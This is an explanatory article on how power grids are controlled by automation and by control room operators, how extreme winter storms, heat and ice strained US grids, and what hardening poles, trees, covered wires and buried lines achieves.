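# Automated power grids: resilience to extreme weather and human oversight of control

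## How a power grid is controlled and where people come in

A power grid is the network of power plants, lines, transformers and switches that produces electricity and delivers it to customers. Much of its control is automatic. Devices in substations, the sites where lines meet and voltages change, disconnect damaged lines in a fraction of a second, and power plants adjust their own output from moment to moment. People in control rooms work more slowly, planning ahead and giving orders over minutes and hours. Storms, heat, ice and fire strain the grid, and the organisations that run grids have responded with more automation, lately including machine learning. How much of this automation a person can oversee depends first on the physics of the grid.

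A grid operator is the organisation that runs a network, and a control room operator is the person on shift who monitors the network and issues orders.

Electricity leaves a power plant at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into a 2003 failure that hit an area of some 50 million people. Transformers raise the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for the transmission network, which carries power over long distances. Near towns, other transformers lower it again for the distribution network, which delivers power to customers. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current along a wire, and power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage moves the same power with less current. Heat losses in a wire rise with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter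 for the same power. Transmission lines form a mesh with several routes between most points, while distribution lines usually branch outward like a tree, so one broken distribution line can black out everyone beyond the break.

### Balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every instant. This holds even with batteries, which count as demand while they charge and as supply while they discharge.

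On an alternating-current grid, the current reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of full cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). North America runs at 60 Hz, and Europe and Australia at 50 Hz. Any mismatch between supply and demand changes the frequency, because conventional generators spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines (their inertia), so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

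The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. Frequency is the same throughout a connected system, so when a large plant fails in Florida, the frequency also falls in Ontario, though only slightly, because many other generators share the loss. Large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. If frequency keeps falling, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid, a step called load shedding.

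### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is common to a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so grid operators have to manage it locally. Much of that work concerns reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle to build up the magnetic fields in motors and transformers but does no net work. Equipment that consumes reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it, such as a generator or a capacitor bank, raises the voltage. On heavily loaded lines, reactive power travels only short distances, so a shortage in a city has to be met by a source nearby.

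Transmission lines consume reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage can sag on a busy network and climb too high on a quiet one. Low voltage damages motors and can keep falling until it collapses, at which point automatic devices disconnect customers or generators. High voltage can exceed what the insulation withstands and cause arcs. Most generators have an automatic voltage regulator, which adjusts the current in the generator's magnets to change how much reactive power the generator supplies.

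### Line limits and the N-1 rule

Power lines also have a limit on how much current they can carry, because current heats the metal and makes the line stretch and sag. If the line comes too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Grid operators cannot simply reduce the flow on an overloaded line, because power divides among all the available paths according to how strongly each one opposes the current. They relieve a line mainly by raising output at some power plants and lowering it at others.

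Because any component can fail without warning, grid operators follow the N-1 rule: the grid must survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line or a large generator. For example, if three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW (megawatts), carry a total of 200 MW, each carries about 67 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 100 MW each, which is exactly their rating, so they stay in service. If the total is 240 MW instead, each line carries 80 MW, and a display of present flows shows nothing wrong. But if one line fails, the other two carry 120 MW each, overheat and trip (disconnect automatically). The full 240 MW must then flow through other parts of the grid or be cut off. This is how a cascade begins, a series of failures in which each disconnection overloads the remaining components.

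For *n* equal lines of rating *R*, the safe total is (*n* − 1) × *R*. With three 100 MW lines, this is 200 MW, which leaves a third of the capacity unused in case a line fails. A total of 240 MW exceeds this limit, but only contingency analysis reveals the breach. In this analysis, software removes each component in turn from a model of the grid and calculates the effect on the others.

The rule applies again after every failure. With one line gone and 200 MW still flowing, the grid is intact but no longer secure, because losing a second line would put all 200 MW on the last one. Control room operators have to bring the total down to 100 MW. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that NERC's policy at the time of the 2003 blackout gave them at most 30 minutes to restore that margin. Real lines usually have a higher emergency rating, which gives operators some of this time, and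 grid operators protect a few areas against two simultaneous losses, for instance where two lines share the same towers. The rule's weakness is the assumption that failures come one at a time. The task force warned that several failures in one area are probably connected, and a storm is an obvious common cause.

### From a sensor to the control room and back

Control room operators monitor the grid remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes SCADA systems as collecting data from distant field stations and sending commands to them from one central place.

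Instruments in a substation measure quantities such as the power flowing on a tie-line, a line that links two neighbouring grid operators' areas. A field unit converts each measurement to a digital value. The central computer polls the field units one after another, typically every two to six seconds, so the readings on the screen were taken at slightly different times. The readings then go to the energy management system, the control centre's core software. *Real Time Grid Management* dates centralised control centres to the 1950s and traces the push to give every utility such software to the north-eastern US blackout of 1965.

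For a tie-line, the software combines the reading with the frequency to calculate the area control error, the amount by which an area is failing to do its share. Leaving out small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

area control error = (actual outflow − scheduled outflow) − 10 × *B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

*B* is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much help the area must give when frequency deviates, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. In NERC's worked example, *B* is −50, the area has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is drawing 310, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first bracket is −10 MW and the frequency term is −5 MW, so subtracting the second from the first gives an error of −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high, because only 5 MW of the extra 10 MW it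 is drawing counts as its contribution to lowering the frequency.

The software then signals selected power plants to raise output, without needing anyone's approval. The plants generate more, and a later poll shows a smaller inflow.

A command takes longer to get back to the substation when a person handles the reading. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a presentation by two researchers at a US national laboratory and a control systems supervisor at a Texas utility, lists the steps that would follow if the line neared its limit and an alarm appeared: work out what the measurement means and whether it is normal, ask what will happen if the condition persists, compare remedies by simulation, then act and verify. The action may be an instruction to a power plant or a switching command, which SCADA carries to the substation to open or close a circuit breaker. The next readings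 show whether it worked. The presentation identifies the bottleneck as a lack of decision tools, with too many displays and too much manual work between the alarm and the decision.

### A shift in the control room

Controllers spend most of a normal shift preventing such alarms. *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller*, from the Australian market operator AEMO, describes a 12-hour day or night shift. It starts with a handover, in which the outgoing controller summarises the state of the system and its outlook for the next 12 hours. The incoming controller then runs dispatch (deciding which plants produce how much), keeps voltages in range, manages equipment outages and responds to incidents, working with shift partners, a shift manager and the companies that own the lines and power plants.

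NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes teams in Britain's national control centre that look roughly 24, 12 and 4 hours ahead, including one that only forecasts demand. Maintenance planning starts earlier, and NESO's *A day in the life of Ian Larsson* follows a regional planner who works on each week's outages from three weeks ahead until the day before. He accepts or rejects requests to take equipment out of service after studying whether the remaining network would still be secure, and control centre engineers write the switching documents overnight.

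According to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room*, PJM coordinates the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., and its control room operators monitor more than 88,000 miles of transmission lines and direct power producers to raise or lower output. PJM does not own those lines, so its staff depend on other companies to carry out their orders. The operators prepare with hundreds of "what-if" scenarios, including extreme weather, and PJM has them train for eight weeks a year, partly to cope with stress and fatigue.

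### Layers of control by response time

A control room operator needs minutes to read an alarm, think and act, but some faults destroy equipment in far less than a second. Grids therefore have several layers of control. The times below draw on NERC and on *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021), a paper for the US Department of Energy.

| Layer | Response time | What it does | Person in the loop? |
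|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About 5 milliseconds to detect a fault, plus a few 60-Hz cycles for the breaker to open | Disconnect faulty equipment | Never; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Generator response | Begins at once, runs for up to a minute or so | Stops a rise or fall in frequency | Never; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Central frequency correction | New data about every 4 seconds, effect over 1–10 minutes | Returns frequency to normal | Supervises, and can adjust by hand |
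| Dispatch | From about 10 minutes to hours | Changes plant output and rebuilds reserves | Yes |
| Planning | Hours to years | Forecasts demand, schedules outages, decides what to build | Yes |

The time boundaries between levels of control are approximate. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, an article on an engineering trade site, gives a response time of 200 seconds for central correction and 15 minutes for dispatch.

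A protection relay is a device that disconnects equipment automatically when current, voltage or frequency passes a set limit. It relies almost entirely on local measurements, because sending a signal to a distant control centre and back would add delay and another possible point of failure. Generators also respond locally. A governor, which works much like a car's cruise control, measures the generator's speed and admits more steam or water when it drops. With a typical setting, a plant would use its full output range to counter a frequency deviation of 5%, or 3 Hz. A drop of 0.06 Hz therefore raises output by 2% of capacity, which is 10 MW for a 500 MW unit. Because every governor follows the same kind of rule, thousands of generators can respond together without communicating. Governors only stop the frequency from falling further, and the central correction has to bring it back to 60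 Hz.

Dagle and Schoenwald point out that most controls are either relays, which are fast but lack information about the wider grid, or control centres, which have that information but are slow and involve people. They want to fill the gap with coordinated controllers that use networked sensors, batteries and solar plants to act over wide areas within a fraction of a second to tens of seconds. This would change people's role, because until now decisions that needed information about the whole grid have mostly been slow enough for someone to take part in them.

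### Four modes of control

In manual control a person decides and acts, as when a control room operator sees reserves running low and orders a plant to start. In confirmed control, software proposes an action and a person approves it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes using machine learning this way, to give control room operators real-time recommendations while the operators make the decisions. Choi and colleagues likewise proposed an assistant whose advice a certified operator would be free to reject.

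Under supervised control, the software acts and a person can stop it. The standard case is central frequency correction, which sends new signals every few seconds, too often for anyone to vet them. The control room operator therefore watches whether the area control error stays within limits and steps in if it does not. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) provides for either manual or automated dispatch at this level, so the operator can actually step in. Under fully automatic control, software or a device acts and people learn of it afterwards. For example, when a relay trips a line, a control room operator first learns of it from a changed symbol on the screen.

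Fully automatic devices still depend on decisions people make beforehand. An engineer sets the relay's threshold months or years before the fault, and for some wide-area schemes grid operators choose the response in advance and arm it when conditions require it. People oversee these systems by checking settings and studies, and a mistake in either may stay hidden until the device operates.

NIST recommends designing industrial control systems so that they can step down from full automation to an emergency state with operators more involved, and from there to manual operation. In a grid, the fast local layers of control make that step less abrupt. Dagle and Schoenwald write that if a control centre lost all communication with its power plants, the plants would continue at their last assigned output and their governors would keep sharing out any changes in demand. The system could run like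 this for a while, but frequency would be harder to manage, and the risk of failure would grow the longer communication was down.

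## What weather does to generation, demand and lines

Weather strains a grid in three ways. Wind and solar output varies with the wind and sunlight, so control room operators have to make more corrections with less warning. Extreme cold, heat and drought disable power plants of every kind, often many at once, and interrupt their fuel supply. Storms break wires, and crews have to find, isolate and repair every break. Responding to an ice storm can require thousands of small decisions, whereas a shortage of generation requires a few large ones made quickly.

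### Output and demand that follow the weather

Most of the measurements here come from four episodes of severe US winter weather: Storm Uri in February 2021, Storm Elliott in December 2022, a run of storms in January 2025, and Storm Fern in January 2026. *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), a joint review by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, compares the hour of highest generation in each of the first three. US wind farms produced 29 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) in that hour during Uri, 46 during Elliott and 76 in January 2025, compared with 52 in an ordinary winter hour. Wind capacity grew by 20% between 2020 and 2023, which explains some of the rise, but most of the difference came from the weather. Solar plants supplied only 1 GW in the peak hour during Elliott and 5 GW in January 2025, because winter demand tends to peak when the sun is low or down.

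Demand also follows the weather, as people turn up their heating or air conditioning. Grid operators schedule plants a day or more ahead, so they have to make up for any forecast error on the day. FERC and NERC give the worst day-ahead underestimates of demand as 11.8% in Uri, 12.5% in Elliott and 14% in the storms of January 2024. In January 2025 the worst error ranged from 2.7% to 9.2% depending on the grid operator, and at peak demand every operator was within 3%. Even a 3% error at PJM's winter record of 145 GW, set that month, would be about 4.35 GW, the output of four large power plants.

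Better models account for part of the improvement in forecasts. New England's grid operator uses 14 models, and an operator in the Southeast added wind speed to its own, though its staff credited the improvement mostly to experience. People's behavior is still hard to predict. PJM's largest forecast error of the month, 3.54%, came on a public holiday, when many schools and businesses were closed.

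During Winter Storm Fern, by contrast, PJM overestimated demand, with relatively high errors, according to RTO Insider's *January 2026 winter storm* (2026). Demand in Texas was also lower than forecast, which ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes to cloud cover that kept some areas warmer and to closed schools and businesses. Overestimating demand is safer than underestimating it, but it can use up scarce fuel in plants that turn out not to be needed.

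Rooftop solar makes demand harder to measure as well as to forecast. Most control rooms have no live measurements of individual rooftops, so operators see only the flow through the substation, which is consumption minus rooftop output. If a town consumes 100 MW while its roofs produce 40 MW, the control room display shows 60 MW. If clouds then cut rooftop output to 10 MW, the display climbs to 90 MW within minutes, even though consumption has not changed. An operator cannot tell from that reading whether a cloud has arrived or a factory has started up, and the two lead to different forecasts for the next hour.

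The hidden solar output also makes disconnecting customers less effective in an emergency. Disconnecting the town while the sun shines relieves the grid of only 60 MW instead of 100 MW. If the rooftop panels were producing more than the town consumed, disconnecting it would make a shortage worse.

### Inertia and the first seconds

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines are inverter-based generation, which means they connect to the grid through power electronics that produce alternating current by rapid switching. Solar panels have no spinning mass, and in most wind turbines the electronics separate the rotor's speed from the grid's frequency. As these plants replace conventional generators, the grid has less energy stored in spinning machines to slow changes in frequency.

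The effect is simple to calculate. Immediately after a power plant fails, frequency falls at this rate:

initial rate of change = *f*₀ × lost power / (2 × stored energy)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, and the stored energy is the total in all spinning machines still connected, measured in megawatt-seconds (1 MW supplied for one second). The factor of 2 appears because the energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

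If a 50 Hz grid loses 1,000 MW of generation with 100,000 MW-seconds of kinetic energy stored in its rotating machines, frequency initially falls at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 100,000), or 0.25 Hz per second. With 40,000 MW-seconds stored, it falls at 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 4 seconds at the first rate and 1.6 seconds at the second. In practice, governors and other automatic responses start to slow the fall before then, but they have less time to act when less energy is stored.

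Control room operators were too slow to make this decision even when inertia was high. Low inertia makes the grid depend more on automatic devices and on the people who set them up. Operators can still act beforehand by keeping more conventional generators running, buying fast response from batteries, or limiting the largest loss that a single failure could cause. On the grid with 40,000 MW-seconds of inertia, limiting that loss to 400 MW would bring the rate of frequency change back to 0.25 Hz per second.

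In *Testimony of James B. Robb*, NERC's chief executive (Robb, 2026) told a US House subcommittee that many of the new weather-dependent plants cannot provide the same inertia, voltage support and frequency response "in their current configuration". Configuration matters because suitably programmed batteries can inject power within a fraction of a second. Inertia is only one of these services, and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 was mainly a failure of voltage control.

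### How cold, heat and drought disable power plants

Conventional plants can run on demand, but only if their equipment and fuel supply survive the weather. FERC attributed 44.2% of unplanned outages, output reductions and failed starts during Winter Storm Uri to freezing and another 31.4% to fuel problems. Sensing lines, the thin pipes that carry pressure or level signals to a plant's instruments, are among the most vulnerable parts. POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* explains that they hold fluid that barely moves and often have no insulation or heating. If one freezes, the plant's controls can receive a false reading and shut down a machine that is working properly.

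POWER Magazine also describes two transformer trips in Texas in February 2025. Both were failures of monitoring as much as of cold-weather equipment, and they show how little a person may see beforehand. A low-oil alarm from one plant's transformer reached a remote operations centre, but the system did not route it for an immediate response, and the transformer tripped a day later. The other transformer tripped without any warning reaching SCADA, after badly calibrated switches produced a false low-oil reading.

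By January 2025, freezing accounted for 18% of the outages with a known cause, while mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 54%. This is consistent with better winter protection, but plant owners had reported causes for only 4,773 of the 11,298 outages when FERC and NERC collected the data.

Gas plants are also vulnerable because most store no gas on site and depend on wells and pipelines that the same cold affects. Wells freeze just as homes and power plants need more gas. During Fern, US gas production fell by about 10 billion cubic feet a day, roughly half the drop in Uri and Elliott, according to PJM figures cited in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* (Goggin, 2026). For several days all of New England's gas-fired generation relied on injections of liquefied natural gas. Gas supply also depends on electricity, since cutting power to a pipeline's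 compressor station can stop fuel from reaching power plants downstream.

Weather also limits coal, wind, solar and hydropower. Coal piles and the rivers that carry coal barges can freeze. Ice builds up on turbine blades, and snow covers solar panels. NERC (2025) found that most of the generating units claiming that no commercially viable protection existed were wind or solar. In hot, dry weather, cooling water can become too warm for coal plants to run at full output. *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* (Patel, 2026) reports that planners and grid operators now assume extreme heat as an operating condition. Drought reduces hydropower. *Market reforms bolster grid, may lower costs this winter* (Howland, 2026) describes lower hydropower output this winter because of historically low water in the Colorado River basin.

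These problems force operators to make some decisions earlier. One Florida plant needs 48 hours to start from cold, so the grid operator had to commit it before the January 2025 snow arrived. In *Winter Storm Fern*, Romero Luna (2026) explained for PJM's independent market monitor that PJM scheduled plants before the cold set in because temperatures were going to fall below the point at which some units can start. Other decisions come late, as when New York's grid operator, NYISO (2026), had to call up extra plants shortly after publishing its day-ahead schedule because the gas system had so little flexibility. Faster control would not have helped much in either case, since software cannot shorten a boiler's start-up time or increase the gas supply in a pipeline.

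### Four winters compared

FERC and NERC's joint reviews allow a rough comparison.

| Event | Peak unplanned generation outages | Area covered | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | Texas and south-central US | 23,418 MW |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | Part of the eastern grid | 5,400 MW |
| January 2025 | 71,022 MW | Most of the eastern and Texas grids | None |
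| Fern, January 2026 | Comparable to January 2025 | Midwest, Northeast and South | None |

The totals are not directly comparable because they cover different areas. In Texas, peak outages fell from 34,290 MW in Uri to 13,990 MW in January 2025. On the eastern grid, they fell from 90,500 MW in Elliott to 57,396 MW in January 2025. Uri was the worst of the four events because its outages were prolonged and hit one small, weakly connected grid. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022) reports that Texas outages averaged 34,000 MW for more than two days, nearly half the grid's highest winter demand that year. Uri also caused a frequency emergency that lasted only minutes.

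Counts of customers without power also need care, because they combine outages with different causes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared 4.5 million people without power in Uri with fewer than one million in Fern, according to GovCIO Media's *DOE Strengthened Grid, Cyber Defenses During Winter Storm Fern*. But grid operators deliberately cut off most of those customers in Uri to save the grid, while ice caused the outages in Fern.

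Operators of the high-voltage grid did not have to shed load during Fern, as they had during Uri and Elliott, but Robb called the storm a near miss. Between 24 January and 3 February, grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, formal notices that supply is or may soon be short. Two were at level 3, the highest, which means load shedding is imminent or under way. The Department of Energy also issued 20 emergency orders during Fern, some of which kept available plants that would otherwise have closed or faced limits on running. Robb pointed out that the storm was milder than first forecast and that closures had reduced demand, so a larger or colder storm might have led to load shedding.

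The strain varied by region. Texas declared no emergency alert, while PJM had 21 GW of generation out of service on the Sunday of the storm, about 16% of afternoon demand, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *‘Real Questions About Winter Performance’ as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026). Yet PJM (2026) reported enough generation to cover demand, reserves and exports, with a peak of 140,049 MW on 29 January. "Near miss" is therefore a judgement about the whole region, made by an official who was urging Congress to speed up construction and slow plant closures. The joint review by FERC and NERC, published in September 2026, partly supports him. It credits better preparation and the emergency orders for a strong performance, but Robb said in the accompanying announcement that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

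NERC has warned that pipeline and transmission limits could still cause shortfalls this winter in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (reported in Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

### The dispute over which fuels failed

Fern also revived an argument about which power plants can be relied on in winter, and most of those arguing have a stake in it. Goggin, of the consultancy Grid Strategies, wrote his report for the Niskanen Center, an advocacy group. The report recommends building more power lines between regions and ending federal orders that keep old coal plants open. He compares output at peak demand with accredited capacity, the amount planners count on from each type of plant. Across PJM and its two large neighbours to the west, MISO and SPP, gas plants delivered 69% of that amount, coal plants 92%, solar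 76% and wind 202%.

Goggin wants to end the Department of Energy's orders, but the department's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) presents them as a success. Its main example is the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which the department says ran at over 650 MW every day from 21 January to 1 February. Goggin uses the same figure to argue the opposite, since 650 MW is only 42% of the plant's capacity. But 650 MW was a minimum, so the plant's average output was higher. His better argument is that MISO had more spare capacity throughout the storm than the 965 MW he attributes to Campbell and two other coal plants under such orders.

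Supporters of fossil fuels point to total output. A department spokesman told Fox News that wind and solar generation "plummeted" across the country. In remarks published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Energy Holds Hearing on the Lessons Learned*, Bob Latta, the Republican chairman of the House energy subcommittee, said intermittent sources were "nowhere to be found" when New England needed them. EPRINC, an energy policy group with roots in the oil industry, calculated that gas, coal and nuclear plants supplied 85% of average demand during the storm and 90% at the peak. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy that sells market analysis to energy companies, judged that gas and coal plants performed well. On 25 January, gas plants produced 25% more and coal plants 30% more than on the previous Sunday, while wind and solar produced less.

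Most of these figures are compatible. Gas and coal plants supplied most of the power and also had many of the failures. Goggin's main measure favours wind because planners count on only a small part of wind capacity. It also penalises gas plants that switched to oil or were not called on. His outage rates are a fairer test of equipment, though they do not count working turbines that stood idle for lack of wind. In PJM, 12% of gas capacity, 18% of coal and 7% of wind was out at the peak.

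Wind output also varied by location. Strong wind let SPP, on the Great Plains, export up to 3,500 MW to its neighbours, while PJM's wind farms produced only 45% of what planners had counted on. Wind and solar did not fail across the whole country, but they were not dependable everywhere. Grid operators had to prepare for gas plants that might fail without notice and for wind that might be plentiful two states away, beyond a congested line.

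### Ice on local lines

Robb attributed the outages of about a million people in Fern to ice that brought down trees and local lines, mainly in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and central Tennessee. The fuel dispute has little to do with why most people lost power. Shafer (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, puts the peak at about 1.1 million customers on the afternoon of 25 January, including 345,000 in Tennessee and 189,000 in Mississippi, counting each electricity meter as one customer. The ice was 1.1 inches (28 mm) thick around Oxford, Mississippi.

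Fern mostly damaged distribution lines, which run closer to trees, while high-voltage transmission lines held up much better. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, reported that ice and wind alone broke none of its transmission towers or wires, and that they failed only where falling trees added their weight. Storms can break transmission lines too, as they did before South Australia's 2016 blackout.

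Repairs took longer where there was more ice. Georgia, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas had restored power to at least 99% of customers by the third day. Mississippi had restored power to 51% by then, and needed nearly two weeks to reach 98%. Shafer attributes the delays to the damage rather than the utilities' response. His employer, PowerOutage.com, sells outage data to utilities, so his view warrants some caution, but the pattern across states fits his explanation.

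The evidence therefore supports two separate reasons for automation. First, weather-dependent generation makes supply less predictable, and where it displaces spinning machines, there is less time to stop a fall in frequency. Second, broken local lines create more switching decisions at once than a control room can easily handle. Faster frequency control would not have reconnected any of the million customers who lost power in Fern. Automatic switching could have helped those with an intact line nearby, but many in northern Mississippi had to wait for crews to replace the poles.

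## Strengthening equipment against storms, floods and fire

Grid operators can prevent many of these breaks by hardening equipment, which means strengthening it, shielding it or moving it away from danger. People choose the design, regulators usually approve the spending, and a finished pole or flood wall needs no operator, so no decision is left to software. Most of the measured results come from Florida, whose regulator ordered utilities to strengthen their networks after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, and from California, where power lines have started some of the most destructive wildfires.

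### Measuring resilience

Utilities summarise outages with two averages. SAIDI (system average interruption duration index) is the total time customers spend without power in a year, divided by the number of customers served. SAIFI (system average interruption frequency index) is the number of interruptions per customer. If a utility has 1,000 customers and its only outage of the year cuts off 200 of them for 100 minutes, its SAIDI is 20 minutes and its SAIFI is 0.2.

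Utilities often leave "major event days" out of these averages. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) defines these as days when average outage time exceeds a threshold based on the previous five years. The usual threshold, from the engineering standard IEEE 1366, is *e*^(α + 2.5β), where α and β are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithms of daily SAIDI. Excluding these days is useful because one hurricane can cause more outage time than a year of ordinary faults and hide whether a utility is maintaining its lines. But it also removes the days that matter most for resilience, and a run of bad storms raises the threshold for later years.

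Duke Energy Florida reported an average of about 64 minutes of outages per customer in 2025, its lowest in more than two decades, and credited hardening for much of it. The figure excludes named storms, and the company's president said that "Mother Nature spared us" that year. The company estimates that self-switching lines prevented 3.3 million hours of customer outages during Hurricane Milton in 2024. Spread over 2 million customers, that is about 100 minutes each, more than the entire 2025 average.

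In Puerto Rico in 2025, the average customer lost power for 23 hours because of major events and 36 hours for other reasons. Excluding major events, as is usual, would therefore hide 39% of the total. Measures of reliability and resilience can also move in opposite directions. In *Undergrounding and the journey to improving resiliency*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Hampton and Perkel (2026) report that reliability has improved over the long term while indicators of resilience have worsened.

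A resilience curve plots the share of customers with power against time, and the area between the curve and 100% is the service lost. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, the share of affected Florida customers without power ran 1%, 53%, 87%, 60%, 41%, 30%, 18%, 11%, 6%, 3%, 2% and 1%, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Review of Florida's Electric Utility Hurricane Preparedness and Restoration Actions 2018* (2018). If these readings are a day apart, as they appear to be, they add up to about 3.1 days without power per affected customer. The curve also shows that many people had power back within two days and a few waited more than a week, which the average does not show. Hardening makes the initial drop smaller and can speed up recovery because crews have less to rebuild.

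### Poles and towers

Utilities strengthen pole lines mainly against wind, by installing thicker poles, adding poles to shorten the spans, or bracing poles with guy wires. A standard 40-foot wooden pole costs less than $1,000, and each step up in strength class adds about $100, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Utility Pole Maintenance and Upgrades* (2024). The guide cites an EPRI estimate that going up two classes could eliminate 90% of breakage at 35% higher cost. Labour and related work cost far more than the wood. Duke Energy Florida budgeted $10,800 per pole for inspection and replacement, and Hawaiian Electric budgeted $93,700 per critical pole, including extra poles and bracing.

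Poles need inspection because rot weakens them below their rated strength. Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest utility, checks about an eighth of its 1.4 million distribution poles each year. FPL's *Final Revised 2026-2035 Storm Protection Plan* (2025) describes how contractors dig 18 inches down beside wooden poles and bore into them to look for decay.

Irma was the first large test of the Florida programme. At FPL, 26 of 124,518 hardened distribution poles failed (0.02%), compared with 2,834 of 1,063,684 other poles (0.27%), a rate about 13 times higher. At Tampa Electric, the failure rate for other poles was only about twice that for hardened ones. FPL's comparison probably overstates the benefit of hardening, because its hardened group contained only poles on feeders, the main lines of the distribution network. The other group included poles on laterals, the branch lines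 that often run through back gardens and close to trees.

Customers benefited less than the pole counts suggest. In Irma, 69% of FPL's hardened overhead feeders lost power, compared with 82% of its other overhead feeders. But crews needed only half as many working hours to restore a hardened feeder. According to the Florida Public Service Commission, engineers design hardened lines to withstand wind, not falling trees, and trees were the largest cause of outages. A branch can knock out a line while leaving every pole standing, and crews can fix that much faster than a row of broken poles.

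Utilities replace wooden transmission structures with steel or concrete ones. Duke Energy Florida paid an average of $26,000 per structure between 2006 and 2020. After Hurricane Irma, it had to repair or replace 139 wooden transmission poles but none of its 29,499 hardened structures. Steel still needs upkeep, and corrosion at the base brought down one of the company's older steel towers.

### Trees, covered wires and buried lines

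Cutting back trees is the cheapest way to protect a mile of line, though crews must repeat it every few years. FPL plans to spend $123.5 million a year on 17,559 miles of distribution line, or about $7,000 per mile. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vegetation Management* (2024) cites a Connecticut study in which more intensive trimming reduced outages by 16–48% in thunderstorms and other non-tropical storms. Hurricanes are harder to guard against because they blow down trees outside the strip of land where a utility may cut. A Florida analysis found that more frequent trimming would not help in hurricanes of category 3 or above unless that strip were widened.

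Tree clearance also reduces fires. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) studied the California utility PG&E, which had cleared everything within 12 feet of some lines. It compared those lines with others that had almost the same predicted fire risk but only routine trimming. The extra clearance reduced ignitions from vegetation by 48% on high-risk days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 73%, so the true effect could be small.

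Covered conductors are overhead wires in a polymer sheath, so a branch that touches one is less likely to cause a short circuit or a spark. Southern California Edison paid $629,000 per mile, including new poles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Utility Wires Investments* (2024). In New England, Eversource Energy recorded two-thirds fewer storm outages per mile on covered wires than on bare ones. European experience suggests about 75% fewer faults, but EPRI's *Covered Conductors to Reduce Wildfire Risk* (2018) warns that good comparative data are hard to find. California utilities estimate that covering wires reduces the risk of starting a fire by 60–90%. The sheath adds weight, which is a drawback in an ice storm, and the line may need more or stronger poles.

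Burying a line protects it from wind, ice and most trees, and almost eliminates its fire risk. The cost varies widely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Undergrounding Transmission and Distribution Lines* (2024) lists the cost of burying existing distribution lines as $160,000 per mile in rural Wisconsin and $480,000 in rural Virginia. PG&E paid $4.3 million per mile in 2020 and expected the cost to fall to $2.8 million by 2026.

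Burying power lines has produced the best results of any measure here. In Hurricane Irma, 4% of Florida Power & Light's (FPL's) buried laterals lost power, compared with 24% of its overhead ones. The company reports 1.7% against 9.8% in Hurricane Ian in 2022. *FPL's storm-resilient power grid prevents more than 800,000 outages* (2024) reports that buried lines performed 5 to 14 times better than overhead ones in the three hurricanes of 2024. These are not controlled comparisons, because buried and overhead lines run through different neighbourhoods with different trees.

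Buried lines can still lose power when equipment at their ends fails. Irma damaged none of FPL's 51 buried transmission sections, but 13 lost power because of equipment in substations. Floodwater can also reach underground cables, and crews take longer to find and repair faults in them than in overhead lines. During three hurricanes in 2016 and 2017, Duke Energy Florida's customers on underground lines were without power 5–46% longer per interruption than those on overhead lines. Buried cables last 20–40 years, compared with 30–50 for overhead lines.

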